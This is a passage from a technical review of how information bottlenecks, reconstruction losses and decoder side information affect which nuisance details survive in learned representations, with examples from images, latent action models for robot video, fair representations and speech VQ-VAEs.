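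To test for nuisances that they could not add artificially, researchers trained a network to generate face images from the representation of a classifier that predicts 40 facial attributes. With a stronger penalty, the generated faces kept features such as expression and hair colour, but the backgrounds and hairstyles became random. Some of the 40 attributes describe hairstyle, so the penalty may have removed some task information as well. Speech researchers run a similar test by regenerating audio, which a later section covers. If a detail reappears reliably, it must be in the representation, but a detail that doesn't reappear may still be there if the generator failed to use it.

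### Photographs covered by digits

A more widely used test comes from *Information Dropout* (Achille and Soatto, 2016). The method multiplies each activation by a random factor whose logarithm has standard deviation α(x), which the network chooses for each input. The penalty for an active ReLU unit is −log α(x) plus a constant, so halving α(x) adds 0.69 nats before weighting by β. The noise grows with the activation, so the encoder cannot reduce the noise's relative effect by scaling up its outputs.

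Achille and Soatto tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs covered with MNIST digits. One network learned to classify the photographs, and a second tried to identify the digit from the first network's representation. As β rose, the second network made more errors. The first made fewer, which Achille and Soatto attribute to less overfitting. They tested photograph classification with and without noise, but digit recovery only with noise.

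In another experiment, each image contained one MNIST digit among 21 distracting shapes. A map of the penalty across the image showed where information was passing through the network. At small β, information about both the digit and the distractors passed through. At larger β, the network dropped the distractors once its units covered a large enough area to recognise them. The map alone was enough to locate the digit, so the noise level can itself carry information about the input.

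Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Drop-Bottleneck*, used the covered photographs to compare VIB with a method that drops whole features. Each feature Xᵢ has a learned probability pᵢ of becoming zero, and the penalty is

Σ H(Xᵢ)(1 − pᵢ)

A feature with 4 bits of entropy and a drop probability pᵢ of 0.75 therefore contributes 1 bit. For uses that need a stable code, a deterministic version keeps every feature with pᵢ below 0.5 and removes the others.

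Kim and colleagues trained both methods on the photographs with codes of 32, 64 and 128 features, froze the encoders, and trained a logistic classifier to identify the digit. With noisy codes, increasing β to about 0.1 divided by the number of features raised the digit error for both methods to about 90%, the level of guessing, and barely changed the error on the photographs. Stronger compression increased the error on the photographs too. But the digit classifier was linear, so a nonlinear probe might have recovered more, as one did from the EEG representations.

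### What the noise-free mean still contains

The results differed when Kim and colleagues removed the noise. For VIB, they used the encoder's mean as the code. Errors on the photographs then began to rise before the digit error reached its maximum, so no setting hid the digit completely from the linear probe without losing some accuracy on the photographs. Drop-Bottleneck's deterministic code still largely removed the digit information, especially at larger β.

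The VIB penalty limits the information in a noisy draw but not in the mean. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, an observer with one draw could tell two recordings of the same sentence apart 69% of the time, while an observer with the mean would always be right. The mean can fully reveal a nuisance even when the penalty is very small. Suppose a component has σ = 1 and a mean of 0.1 for one speaker and −0.1 for the other. The penalty is only 0.005 nats, and a single draw identifies the speaker 54% of the time, but the mean always identifies the speaker. The mean loses this information only if training makes it exactly the same for both speakers.

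Drop-Bottleneck avoids much of this problem because it sets each removed feature to zero for every input. But it leaves the remaining features unchanged, including any nuisance information in their low-order digits. On ImageNet, its deterministic code reached at least 75% accuracy with only 8 of 1,024 features, but even eight continuous features don't strictly limit how much information the code can hold.

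Deploying the mean gives the same output for an input every time. Kim and colleagues used the mean at test time for the conditional entropy bottleneck, as its developers advised. Anyone who deploys the mean should run the probes on it, since a test on noisy codes shows only what a single draw reveals. To keep the protection that noise provides, the system can draw one code per input, store it, and discard the mean and the noise level. Drawing a new code for each request would let a recipient average the noise away. Rounding the mean to a finite codebook also limits how much information it can carry, but the rounded code needs its own test because a nuisance may survive the rounding.

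## Compression against reconstruction: which details survive

In an earlier example, a codebook with two vectors recorded whether a speaker was loud or quiet and lost the word, because loudness accounted for more of the squared error. The same can happen with any code whose decoder has to rebuild the input, because under a tight limit the encoder keeps the details that lower the reconstruction error most, whether or not the task needs them. Rate-distortion theory gives the exact result in simple cases. Latent action models, which infer actions from unlabelled video, are a practical test.

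### The rate-distortion curve

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, gives the lowest rate for an average error of at most D:

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all codes with E[d(X,X̂)] ≤ D

Here X̂ is the reconstruction and d is the error measure, often the squared difference. For a Gaussian variable with variance s, the lowest possible squared error at r bits is exactly s · 2^(−2r), the formula given earlier as an approximation for rounding error. Each bit divides the error by four, so the first bit removes three quarters of the original error and the second removes only three sixteenths.

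The curve of lowest distortion D against rate R therefore falls steeply at first and then flattens. Minimising D + βR gives a point on this curve. As *Interpreting Rate-Distortion of Variational Autoencoder and Using Model Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains, β is the negative of the curve's slope at that point, so one more unit of rate lowers the objective only if it reduces distortion by more than β.

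A variational autoencoder whose KL penalty is weighted by β minimises the same sum, with the penalty in place of the rate. *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (2026) treats β as a control on compression that approximately traces the curve. With vector quantisation, changing the codebook size K moves the model along the curve. Neither curve shows which details of the input the bits describe.

### A weak signal and a strong nuisance

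Suppose the input is two independent Gaussian numbers, a signal with variance 1 that the task needs and a nuisance with variance 4. The decoder must reconstruct both, and the distortion is the sum of their squared errors. The best code allocates each small increment of rate to whichever number currently has the larger error.

The nuisance starts with the larger error, so the whole first bit goes to it, lowering its error from 4 to 1. This equals the signal's error when the code carries no information about the signal. The code then divides any further bits evenly between the two. With 2 bits in total, the nuisance gets 1.5 and the signal 0.5, and each has a remaining error of 0.5.

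With the rate in nats, minimising D + βR leaves an error of β/2 in every number whose variance exceeds β/2, and the code ignores the others. This gives the following codes:

| β | Total bits | Bits for the nuisance | Bits for the signal | Nuisance error | Signal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
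| 0.25 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Stronger compression makes this code worse for the task. As β rises from 0.25 to 2, the code loses all information about the signal but keeps one bit about the nuisance. An encoder trained to predict only the signal would use 2 bits for it and reach an error of 0.06 instead of 0.5.

If the nuisance has a variance of 0.25 instead of 4, the order reverses. The first bit then goes entirely to the signal, so a code of up to one bit contains no information about the nuisance. Compression under a reconstruction loss can therefore remove nuisances, but only those that contribute little to the error.

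These figures assume an ideal code that compresses many inputs together. A codebook that rounds one input at a time does somewhat worse. With K = 2 and a nuisance variance of 4, the best codebook still uses its one bit on the nuisance, but the error left in the nuisance is 1.45 instead of 1. With K = 4, a codebook that divides the nuisance into four levels and ignores the signal has a total error of 1.47, while one with two levels for each has 1.82. Such a quantiser can therefore favour the nuisance at larger K than the theory suggests.

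The order also depends on the error measure. If squared errors in the signal counted 16 times as much, the first bit would go to the signal even with the stronger nuisance. A VAE uses −log p(x|z) as its distortion, which amounts to squared error if the decoder assumes Gaussian noise of a fixed size. If the decoder can instead learn any distribution, the lowest possible distortion is H(X) − I(Z;X), so every bit lowers the distortion by one bit, whichever part of the input it describes. At β = 1, the rate term rises by the same amount, so the total loss stays the same and favours neither the signal nor the nuisance. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (2017) points out that the standard VAE objective cannot distinguish between codes that reach this lowest distortion, which range from those that keep nothing about the input to those that keep all of it.

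### High-variance detail in photographs

Real photographs show a similar mismatch. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) ranked the directions of variation in a set of images by how much pixel variance each explains. Autoencoders learned the top directions first. The paper also reports classifiers trained on filtered images from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. Accuracy was 45% with only the top directions, which together explain 90% of the variance, and 55% with only the bottom directions, which explain 20%.

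The mismatch was worse for images with backgrounds, finer classes or higher resolution. For images without a background, a small number of top directions worked well for both reconstruction and classification. Reconstruction error was also a poor predictor of accuracy. On a ten-class set of photographs, networks with the same error ranged from 50% to almost 90% accuracy. These experiments did not include nuisance labels, so they show that reconstruction neglects useful detail but not exactly what is learned instead.

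### How latent action models work

Video is a more direct test when researchers know which actions produced it. Robots can learn from recordings that pair each camera frame with the command the robot carried out, but such recordings are expensive, and most video has no commands attached. A latent action model tries to infer the missing actions from the frames alone. It has two networks, which train together:

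1. The inverse model receives the current frame o and the next frame o′, and produces a code z, the latent action.
2. The forward model receives the current frame and the code, and predicts the next frame. The loss is the error of this prediction.

Without a limit on z, the inverse model could encode the whole next frame in it. Designers therefore add a bottleneck, hoping that the action is the shortest description of what changed. *From Video to Control* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes both a VIB-style penalty and vector quantisation as common choices. After training, the inverse model labels a large video collection with codes. A policy, the network that chooses actions, then learns to predict the code from the current frame. A small set of recordings with real commands is enough to train a decoder from codes to commands.

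Here, the input X is the pair of frames, Y is the action, and N is any change the action did not cause, such as a person walking past or a shaking camera. The forward model already has the current frame, so the code does not need to describe a static background (the next section covers this use of side information). But the forward model cannot predict where the passer-by will be, so encoding this movement lowers the loss.

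### The linear model is principal component analysis

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed a version in which both networks are linear. Each frame is a vector, and the next frame is the current one plus the effect of the action, q, plus other changes, ε:

o′ = o + q + ε

The inverse model computes z = Co + Do′, and the forward model predicts Ao + Bz, where A, B, C and D are matrices that training adjusts. Substituting these into the prediction error gives

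(I − A − BC − BD)o + (I − BD)(q + ε)

If the changes are uncorrelated with the current frame, the average squared error is the sum of the two terms' average squared errors. Because A has no size limit, training can choose it to make the first term zero. That leaves the average of ‖(I − BD)(q + ε)‖².

The matrix BD maps its input through z, so its rank is at most the number of components in z. The loss is lowest when BD keeps that many directions in which q + ε varies most and drops the rest, which is principal component analysis. The action effects and the other changes enter the loss only as a sum, so it does not favor either one.

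This model limits the number of directions z can represent rather than the number of bits. A linear decoder cannot recover several measurements from the digits of one number, so the width of z restricts what this model can keep, unlike in most networks. The model selects directions in the same order as in the Gaussian example.

Zhang and colleagues checked the result in simulations with frames of 128 numbers and actions of 8. When only the action changed the frame, a code of 8 components recovered the action completely, without any labels. Random noise spread evenly over all directions made little difference, because it adds the same variance to each and leaves their order by variance unchanged. They then added a second agent whose actions also had 8 dimensions. When the second agent's effects had a quarter of the variance of the first's, the code captured the first agent's actions first,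 and 8 components were still the best choice. When they had four times the variance, the code captured the second agent's actions first, so any code large enough to include the first agent's actions also included all of this nuisance information.

Information about the action can also be missing from z because the action was predictable. In recordings of an expert, the current frame often determines what the expert will do. The forward model can then predict the effect of the action from the frame, and z only has to encode the part of the action that was unpredictable. In the simulations, the more predictable the behaviour was, the less Zhang and colleagues could recover about the action from z. They therefore recommend training on more varied behaviour.

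### Simulated robots with moving backgrounds

Nonlinear networks have the same difficulty. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trained latent action models on 5,000 recordings for each of four simulated bodies, including a running cheetah and a walking humanoid. One version of the recordings was clean, and the other had videos playing in the background, a shaking camera and a body that changed colour. The controllers that produced the movements never saw these distractors, which suggests they were roughly independent of the actions, although the paper describes them as correlated.

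They started from LAPO, a widely used model with a vector-quantised code, and measured how well a linear probe could predict the true action from z. Quantisation made these predictions considerably worse, even on clean recordings. They first suspected codebook collapse, but finite scalar quantisation, which avoids collapse, did not help much. Removing quantisation brought a large improvement on the clean recordings and almost none on those with distractors.

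One reason may be that these actions are continuous, whereas the original LAPO experiments used discrete ones. Nikulin and colleagues also suggest a more general reason: the bottleneck may make the encoder more likely to keep the distractors, because they explain more of the change between frames. The results with distractors fit this explanation but do not establish it, since quality was poor with and without quantisation.

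Four further changes together reduced the probe's error eightfold on recordings with distractors:

- Giving the inverse model frames up to ten steps apart halved the error.
- Widening the code from 128 to 8,192 components reduced it by a further factor of 2.5.
- Predicting a learned representation of the next frame instead of its pixels made training unstable and slightly increased the error at first.
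- Random shifts, rotations and changes of perspective stabilised training and lowered the error again.

A wider code helps, whereas one would expect it to hurt if compression removed the distractors. Nikulin and colleagues reason that an encoder that cannot tell actions from noise does best to describe everything, because the code then includes the actions. In the Gaussian example, widening the code from 1 bit to 4 also reduces the signal error, from 1 to 0.125, but it increases the nuisance information from 1 bit to 2.5.

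A linear probe for the action cannot detect this problem, but the policy has to predict the whole code, including the parts that describe the background. The eightfold improvement in probe error therefore led to at most a twofold improvement in policy performance, and the resulting policies were only slightly better than policies trained directly on the few available labels.

Labels helped much more. Nikulin and colleagues took true actions for up to 128 recordings, about 2.5% of the data, and trained the inverse model to make them linearly predictable from z. This required no additional data, because all the models already used these labels in the last stage to turn codes into commands. Performance rose by a factor of 4.2 on average, to 44% of the performance of a policy trained with every action labelled.

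Labels also made compression much less harmful. Shrinking the code from 8,192 components to 64 reduced performance by 16% with labels and by 63% without them. The labels evidently made the encoder prioritize information about the action, so a smaller code lost mainly other details. But they did not remove the distractors from the whole network. Even in the model trained with labels, a separate decoder could still reconstruct the background videos from the representations of single frames. It could not reconstruct them from the representations of an inverse model trained only to predict actions.

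Nikulin and colleagues chose the training settings using the true actions, which ordinary video doesn't include, so the unlabelled models may do worse in practice. The distractors were also artificial, and real video may contain more or fewer distractors. When the labels came from one body and the unlabelled recordings from three others, training with labels still helped, but the result was no better than learning from the labels alone.

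### Why the next background enters the code

*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proves by contradiction that in a linear model without an information penalty, the best code for reconstruction always depends on the background of the next frame.

The best code depends on the next background. If a code did not, the forward model would miss every unpredictable change in the background. We could then keep the same forward model and replace the inverse model with one that computes the difference between the next frame and the forward model's prediction from the current frame alone. If the code carried this difference in every direction that the forward model can use, the error in those directions would fall to zero. With the original code, that error was at least as large as the variance due to the background, so the new code would be better.

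The proof requires the background to vary in every direction of the frame vector, and it does not establish how much background information the code contains. A penalty can also change the conclusion. In the Gaussian example with a nuisance variance of 0.25 and β = 1, the best code contains half a bit of information about the signal and none about the nuisance. The same penalty would not help against a nuisance with variance 4.

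Lee and colleagues tested a trained LAPA network, a latent action model with a vector-quantised code, on real recordings of a robot arm. Each recording had a second version in which a simulated robot with a different body makes the same movement, so the robot's appearance was the nuisance. They gave the inverse model the real robot's current frame and the simulated robot's next frame, and gave the forward model the real robot's current frame. If the code contained only the movement, the output would show the real robot after moving.

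Instead, the output looked like the second robot, so the code had carried that robot's appearance through the bottleneck. The outputs were scored by peak signal-to-noise ratio, on which a loss of 10 dB means ten times the squared error. Compared with the first robot's true next frame, the output was 7.3 dB worse than a normal reconstruction, or about five times the squared error. Compared with the second robot's next frame, it was only 1.9 dB worse than a normal reconstruction of that robot.

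This is strong evidence that a quantised code can carry a nuisance, but the test is unusual. A robot does not change its body between two frames of an ordinary video, so the code may normally contain less about appearance than it did here. In a second experiment, the nuisance changed as it had in training. A square moved around a small grid in one of four directions, while a row of pixels below it flickered at random. The codebook had five vectors. As the flicker became stronger, the plain model reconstructed the random pixels increasingly well, which is possible only if the code describes them. The square followed a fixed path, so the forward model could predict its movement from the current frame, leaving room in the code for the flicker.

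### Where a bottleneck is enough

The analysis explains why latent action models work in video games and in recordings of a robot against a still background. The action causes most of the change between frames, so the shortest useful description of that change is close to the action itself. Zhang and colleagues' simulations without noise are the ideal case, and the case of the second agent with low variance shows that the models can tolerate some nuisance information.

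A comparison of the same model with and without distractors supports this defence. In *Segment to Focus*, Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026) trained an unquantised version of LAPO on ten simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. The resulting policies succeeded 85% as often as the expert that made the recordings when the background was still, but only 64% as often when videos played in the background.

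The method can also work on varied video. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained models on a large collection of online videos and compared three limits on z: VIB-style noise with a penalty, a penalty that favours sparse codes, and vector quantisation. To test whether the code copied the next frame, they joined unrelated videos and measured the prediction error at the cut. If the code held the whole next frame, the error would not rise there. The error at least doubled in every model. For the high-capacity noisy code, for example, it rose from 0.21 to 0.54 on a scale of perceptual difference.

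A code can hold a robot's appearance without holding a whole scene, so this finding need not conflict with the results of Lee and colleagues. Garrido and colleagues also found that codes with more capacity let the model rebuild more of the new scene, though very poorly. Their models predicted features from a frozen video network instead of pixels, so encoding appearance may have helped prediction less.

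Tighter codes carried less information specific to one video. In another test, Garrido and colleagues inferred a code from one video, applied it to a second, inferred it again from the result and applied it back to the first. On videos of people, the error rose by 3% to 7% with quantised codes and by 34% with the high-capacity noisy code. The noisy code still had the lower error after this round trip, 0.26 against 0.29 for the better quantised code, because it had initially described the movement better. The quantised codes generally missed complex events, such as a person walking into the room.

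Codes of intermediate capacity gave the best predictions when the task was to follow the commands of a robot arm or a moving vehicle. Quantised codes also worked well on these tasks, which Garrido and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the actions. But some high-capacity codes that predicted less well were better for planning.

### Changing what the decoder has to rebuild

Most of the successful remedies leave the bottleneck alone and change which details lower the loss. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation with the strong second agent, adding action labels for 1% of the data was enough for the code to capture the right agent. Lee and colleagues compared three remedies on the robot-arm recordings:

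- With action labels, the code also has to predict the true action.
- With paired recordings, the model infers the code from one version of a movement and uses it to predict the next frame in another version, where the nuisance differs. Details specific to the first version no longer help. In the linear case, this favours directions of change that the two versions share.
- With a frozen image network, the model predicts features from DINOv2, which respond less to the background than pixels do.

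They trained each model five times and repeated the robot-swap test. The last column shows how well the output matched the swapped robot minus how well it matched the original. A positive number means the code carried the swapped robot's appearance.

| Training | Error of a linear probe for the arm's movement (guessing = 1) | Match to swapped robot minus match to original |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.42 | +0.7 dB |
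| With action labels | 0.12 | −4.0 dB |
| With paired recordings | 0.36 | −3.2 dB |
| With DINOv2 features | 0.32 | −3.4 dB |

All three remedies greatly reduced the leakage in this test, but only the labels made the movement much easier to recover. With the other two, the code was still not a good description of the action, so leakage and recovery of the movement need to be measured separately. In a simulated running task with changing colours and camera angles, similar remedies raised the score from 5% of the reference to only 15% to 18%. Predicting optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the image, worked about as well in that task as predicting the actions, and a pretrained network can estimate optical flow without labels.

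Fechner and colleagues changed the error measure to count reconstruction errors only in pixels that belong to the robot, which they found with an existing segmentation network. Describing the background therefore no longer directly reduces the loss. This is the limiting case of giving the signal a larger weight in the Gaussian example. The table shows performance as a percentage of the expert's, for four simulated bodies and for the ten tasks with a robot arm.

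| Training | Bodies, clean | Bodies, with distractors | Arm, clean | Arm, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame (LAPO) | 24 | 8 | 85 | 64 |
| Robot pixels only | 49 | 36 | 83 | 83 |
| Nikulin and colleagues' model with action labels | 61 | 57 | 73 | 78 |

For the robot arm, the new target removed almost all the damage from the distractors. It was less successful for the four bodies, because their distractors included changes to the body's own colour, which a mask cannot separate from its movement. With masking, a code of 64 components predicted the actions as well as one of 256 without it, so a small code became practical once the background no longer took up part of it.

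These experiments measured whether the code contained the action and whether the policies worked, but did not probe the code for background detail. The masked loss neither rewards nor penalises encoding that detail. The mask also requires someone to mark the robot in the first frame. Like action labels and paired recordings, it supplies information about what is relevant that the unlabelled video does not contain.

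## Giving the decoder the nuisance so that the code need not carry it

In a latent action model, the decoder already has the current frame, so the code does not have to describe a static background. The same arrangement can help remove any labelled nuisance. If the decoder receives the nuisance as side information, putting it in the code as well uses bits without lowering the reconstruction error.

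### Where the bits go

In the earlier Gaussian example, with a signal of variance 1 and a nuisance of variance 4, the first bit encoded only the nuisance. If the decoder receives the nuisance separately, the nuisance contributes no error, so the first bit can encode the signal instead and cut its error from 1 to 0.25.

| Total bits | Signal error, decoder without the nuisance | Signal error, decoder with the nuisance |
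|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.004 |

With an information penalty at β = 1, the code held 1.5 bits about the nuisance and 0.5 about the signal. Giving the decoder the nuisance removes those 1.5 bits from the code without changing the signal's bits or error. A codebook of fixed size has no information penalty, so the encoder can use the freed bits for anything else that lowers the error. If the recording also contains a hum with variance 4 and the decoder receives only the voice, the encoder uses its first bit for the hum.

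The side information also has to be accurate. If a speaker label explains only half the variance of the voice, the remaining variance of 2 still exceeds the signal's, so the first half bit goes to the voice. If the label leaves a variance of only 0.25, the code uses its first full bit on the signal before encoding any of the voice.

### A bound on leakage

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, turned this idea into a bound. The chain rule splits the code's information about the input and the nuisance together in two ways:

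I(Z;X) + I(Z;N|X) = I(Z;N) + I(Z;X|N)

The encoder receives only X, so I(Z;N|X) is zero, and therefore

I(Z;N) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|N)

The last term is what the code adds about the input for somebody who already knows the nuisance. It equals H(X|N) − H(X|Z,N). A decoder q(x|z,n) that rebuilds the input from the code and the nuisance has an average loss of at least H(X|Z,N), which gives

I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − H(X|N) + E[−log q(x|z,n)]

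The data fix H(X|N), so training can lower the bound by reducing the information in the code, the reconstruction loss, or both. The bound does not require the nuisance to be independent of the task. But nobody knows H(X|N) for photographs or speech, so measuring how much leakage remains after lowering the bound still requires a probe.

The case of two sentences and two speakers shows what the side information changes. The decoder has to rebuild both the sentence and the speaker, and the loss here is the uncertainty left after decoding plus 0.25 times I(Z;X), in bits.

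| What Z contains | I(Z;N) | Loss, decoder without the speaker | Loss, decoder with the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence and speaker | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sentence only | 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Speaker only | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Nothing | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Without the speaker label, the best code copies everything. With it, the best code holds only the sentence, although nobody has labelled the sentences.

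Gitiaux and Rangwala (2021), in *Fair Representations by Compression*, used the same identity for binary codes and showed that minimising this kind of loss is equivalent to maximising I(X;Z,N) − γI(Z;N), where γ = β/(1 − β). At β = 0.25, adding a bit of leakage lowers this objective as much as losing a third of a bit of information about the input. As β approaches 1, the leakage term dominates, and at β = 1 an empty code scores as well as the code for the sentence.

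A correlation between nuisance and task can make the best code useless on its own. Suppose there are two speakers, and each reads their own sentence 90% of the time and the other's 10%. A decoder that knows the speaker only needs to be told whether they read their own sentence, which takes 0.47 bits on average, instead of the 1 bit needed to identify the sentence without knowing the speaker. This code contains no information about the speaker, but on its own it contains none about the sentence either. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) warn of such degenerate representations in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* and add the task label to training to prevent them.

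Moyer and colleagues also have a version with task labels. It adds a third network to the VIB, a decoder that rebuilds the input from the code and the nuisance. Users can discard this decoder after training, so the deployed system needs no nuisance labels. But the decoder rewards the code for keeping everything about the input except the named nuisance, which works against removing any unnamed nuisance.

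Their penalty on I(Z;X) also differs from the usual one. It compares each code distribution with those of the other inputs in the batch, rather than with a standard normal. This upper bound is very loose when codes form separate clusters. For two equally common clusters with means at 2 and −2 and σ = 0.5, it is 16 nats, while the true information is about 0.69 nats. The bound is therefore a poor estimate, but it strongly discourages separate clusters, including clusters for different values of the nuisance.

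### Why training may miss the best code

Information theorists studied side information long before neural networks used it. Ozyilkan, Ballé and Erkip (2023), in *Neural Distributed Compressor Discovers Binning*, start from a theorem that Wyner and Ziv proved in 1976. If the decoder has side information N and the encoder does not, the lowest rate for a given error is

R(D) = min [I(X;U) − I(N;U)]

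U is the encoder's description of the input. The second term subtracts the part of the description that the decoder can infer from N. The encoder achieves this reduction by binning, which means giving the same code to descriptions that the decoder can tell apart using N.

Ozyilkan and colleagues tested whether a network would learn this when the input was a single random number, equally likely to be positive or negative, and the decoder received its sign. The best encoder gives x and −x the same code, which saves about one bit at high rates. A popular type of neural compressor, which rounds the encoder's output to the nearest integer, did not learn this code. It slightly outperformed the best quantiser without side information at low rates, but at higher rates it did no better than that quantiser, and the decoder made no use of the sign.

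They suggest that networks favour smooth functions and that an ordered line of codes makes it hard to map distant inputs to the same place. Their own compressor, which chooses from an unordered list of codes, did learn to drop the sign. This compressor picks a code directly instead of rounding a vector, so the result may not hold for a VQ-VAE.

Giving the decoder the nuisance can still leave much of it in the code. In *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus, 2018), the inputs were MNIST images and the nuisance was the digit, so the code was supposed to keep only the handwriting style. A classifier recovered the digit from the code of an ordinary variational autoencoder 97.1% of the time. Giving the decoder the digit lowered this to 84.1%, and giving it to the encoder as well lowered it to 75.1%. Guessing would have scored about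 10%. In theory the code should have contained nothing about the digit, and Wang and colleagues blame imperfect training and the limited family of distributions that the networks can represent. *Neural Decomposition* (2020) reports a similar failure on synthetic data from two batches, where a standard conditional autoencoder did not entirely remove the difference between the batches.

Wang and colleagues then added either an adversary or a heavier KL penalty, and both brought the classifier's accuracy close to chance. The adversary harmed the model of the images less than the heavier penalty, which made the generated images blurrier. In the adversarial runs, however, the adversary was also the classifier used to measure leakage, and earlier experiments showed that a new probe can detect leakage that the adversary misses.

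Side information was still useful here. Without it, the decoder can draw the right digit only if the code identifies that digit, so the adversarial objective conflicts with the reconstruction loss. When Wang and colleagues applied the adversary to an autoencoder without side information, the generated images were severely degraded.

### Adversaries and matched distributions

Moyer and colleagues attribute the weakness of adversarial training to the adversary's loss, which, like a probe's, gives only a lower bound on leakage. With a weak adversary, this bound can fall to zero while leakage stays high. The conditional decoder gives an upper bound, so a poor decoder makes leakage seem higher than it is.

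The variational fair autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues is an earlier alternative, in which both the encoder and decoder receive the nuisance. They model the code and the nuisance as independent, but point out that information about the nuisance can still leak into the code, particularly when the nuisance is correlated with the label. They therefore add a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy, which averages many nonlinear features of the codes separately for each value of the nuisance and increases with the differences between the averages. With enough suitable features, the penalty is zero only if the codes have the same distribution for every value of the nuisance, which is a stronger condition than the equal averages that LEACE produces.

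On photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, a linear classifier identified the lighting 96% of the time from the raw images and 57% of the time from the code. Accuracy at recognising the person rose from 78% to 85%. The code still contained considerable information about the lighting, since guessing among five equally common directions would be right 20% of the time. The training combined side information, the matching penalty and a heavily weighted label, so the result does not show how much the side information contributed on its own.

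The effect of the matching penalty is clearer on hospital data. Both a linear and a nonlinear classifier could detect the patient's age group from the code without the penalty, but only the nonlinear one did better than chance once it was added. Louizos and colleagues also sampled a noisy code instead of using the mean, because they found that the noise helped with invariance.

Moyer and colleagues used census records to compare their method with this one and an adversarial method. The task was to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000, and the nuisance was gender. After training each encoder, they trained a new network to recover gender from its codes.

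| Method | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on income |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commoner answer | 67.5% | 75.2% |
| Variational fair autoencoder | 88.2% | 84.2% |
| Adversarial training | 88.8% | 83.1% |
| Conditional decoder with information penalty | 77.6% | 84.2% |

With the conditional decoder, the codes revealed the least about gender, with no loss of accuracy. This held for probes with zero to three hidden layers, but the codes still revealed a good deal. On a smaller set of 1,000 credit records, the three methods were roughly equivalent.

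Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the low leakage reported for the adversarial method. The adversary trained with the encoder was bad at predicting gender, but one trained afterwards did so easily. They did reproduce the published leakage of the variational fair autoencoder using the same linear probe, so its high leakage in the table is probably due to the stronger probe.

These methods limit information with noise. Gitiaux and Rangwala compared noise with a binary code on four data sets, giving the decoder the sensitive attribute in both cases. For the binary code, a second network predicted each bit from the bits before it, and training rewarded codes that were easy to predict, which lowers their entropy. Tightening either bottleneck reduced what new probes could recover about the attribute, even though the training loss had no term for leakage. For the same leakage, the binary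 code supported equally accurate predictions on two data sets and more accurate ones on the other two. They suggest that the noisy method is limited by its assumption that the code's components are independent and normally distributed.

### Changing the voice by changing the label

Speech suits this method because many speech datasets identify the speaker. In the original VQ-VAE experiments, van den Oord and colleagues trained on recordings of 109 people and gave the decoder a speaker label along with the codes. After training, they encoded one person's speech and decoded it with another person's label, which produced the same words in the second person's voice. The rhythm and intonation changed even when the decoder received the original speaker's label, so the code had lost some of that information too.

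To find out what the codes did contain, they trained a model without transcripts, using 128 codes at a rate of 25 per second. They then assigned each code to the phoneme it most often accompanied. With 41 possible phonemes, this mapping was correct 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for always choosing the most common phoneme.

The change of voice shows that the decoder took the voice from the label, but only a probe can test whether the codes still contained information about the voice. They had enough capacity for it, since about 250 codes per second, each chosen from 512, can carry up to 2,250 bits per second.

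### Three bottlenecks with the same decoder

Chorowski, Weiss and colleagues (2019) carried out that test in *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders*, comparing three bottlenecks: a plain narrow layer, a Gaussian VAE with a set allowance of information, and a VQ-VAE. All the models used a WaveNet decoder, which generates a waveform one sample at a time from the codes, the speaker label and the previous samples. By default, the models produced 50 codes per second, and the VAE and VQ-VAE had 14 bits per code, or 700 bits per second.

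They trained separate probes at four points along the path from encoder to decoder:

| Probe point | Size | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | 768 numbers | Before the bottleneck |
| Projection | 64 | After narrowing, before noise or quantisation |
| Bottleneck output | 64 | After noise or quantisation |
| Decoder conditioning | 128 | After a layer that combines neighbouring codes |

Each probe was a small neural network that predicted either the phoneme in each hundredth of a second, the speaker's identity, the speaker's gender, or the spectrogram (the strength of each frequency over time). If the probes predicted the phonemes well and the rest poorly, that would indicate that the code held the content of the speech and little else.

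Probes on the encoder output identified over 70% of phonemes with every bottleneck. After the bottleneck, they still identified 50% to 60% with the narrow layer and the VQ-VAE, depending on how tight the bottleneck was. But the narrow layer also kept the speaker's identity and gave the best spectrogram reconstructions. With the VQ-VAE's codes, probe accuracy fell close to 0% for speaker and to about 50% for gender, which is the level of guessing. The VAE hid the speaker better than the narrow layer did, but it lost phoneme and speaker information more evenly than the VQ-VAE, so it kept less phoneme information and more gender information.

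Most of the speaker information in the VQ-VAE disappeared at the quantisation step, between the second and third probe points. Combining neighbouring codes afterwards improved phoneme recognition without restoring speaker information. Chorowski and colleagues say they do not know whether the VQ-VAE did better because it quantises or because its codes contain no random noise.

The design of the probes may explain part of the difference. To identify a speaker, Chorowski and colleagues averaged the code vectors over a whole segment. A voice stays much the same throughout a segment, so averaging cancels the VAE's noise and keeps the information about the voice, as averaging repeated draws did in an earlier example. Phonemes change from moment to moment, so a phoneme probe can't remove the noise this way.

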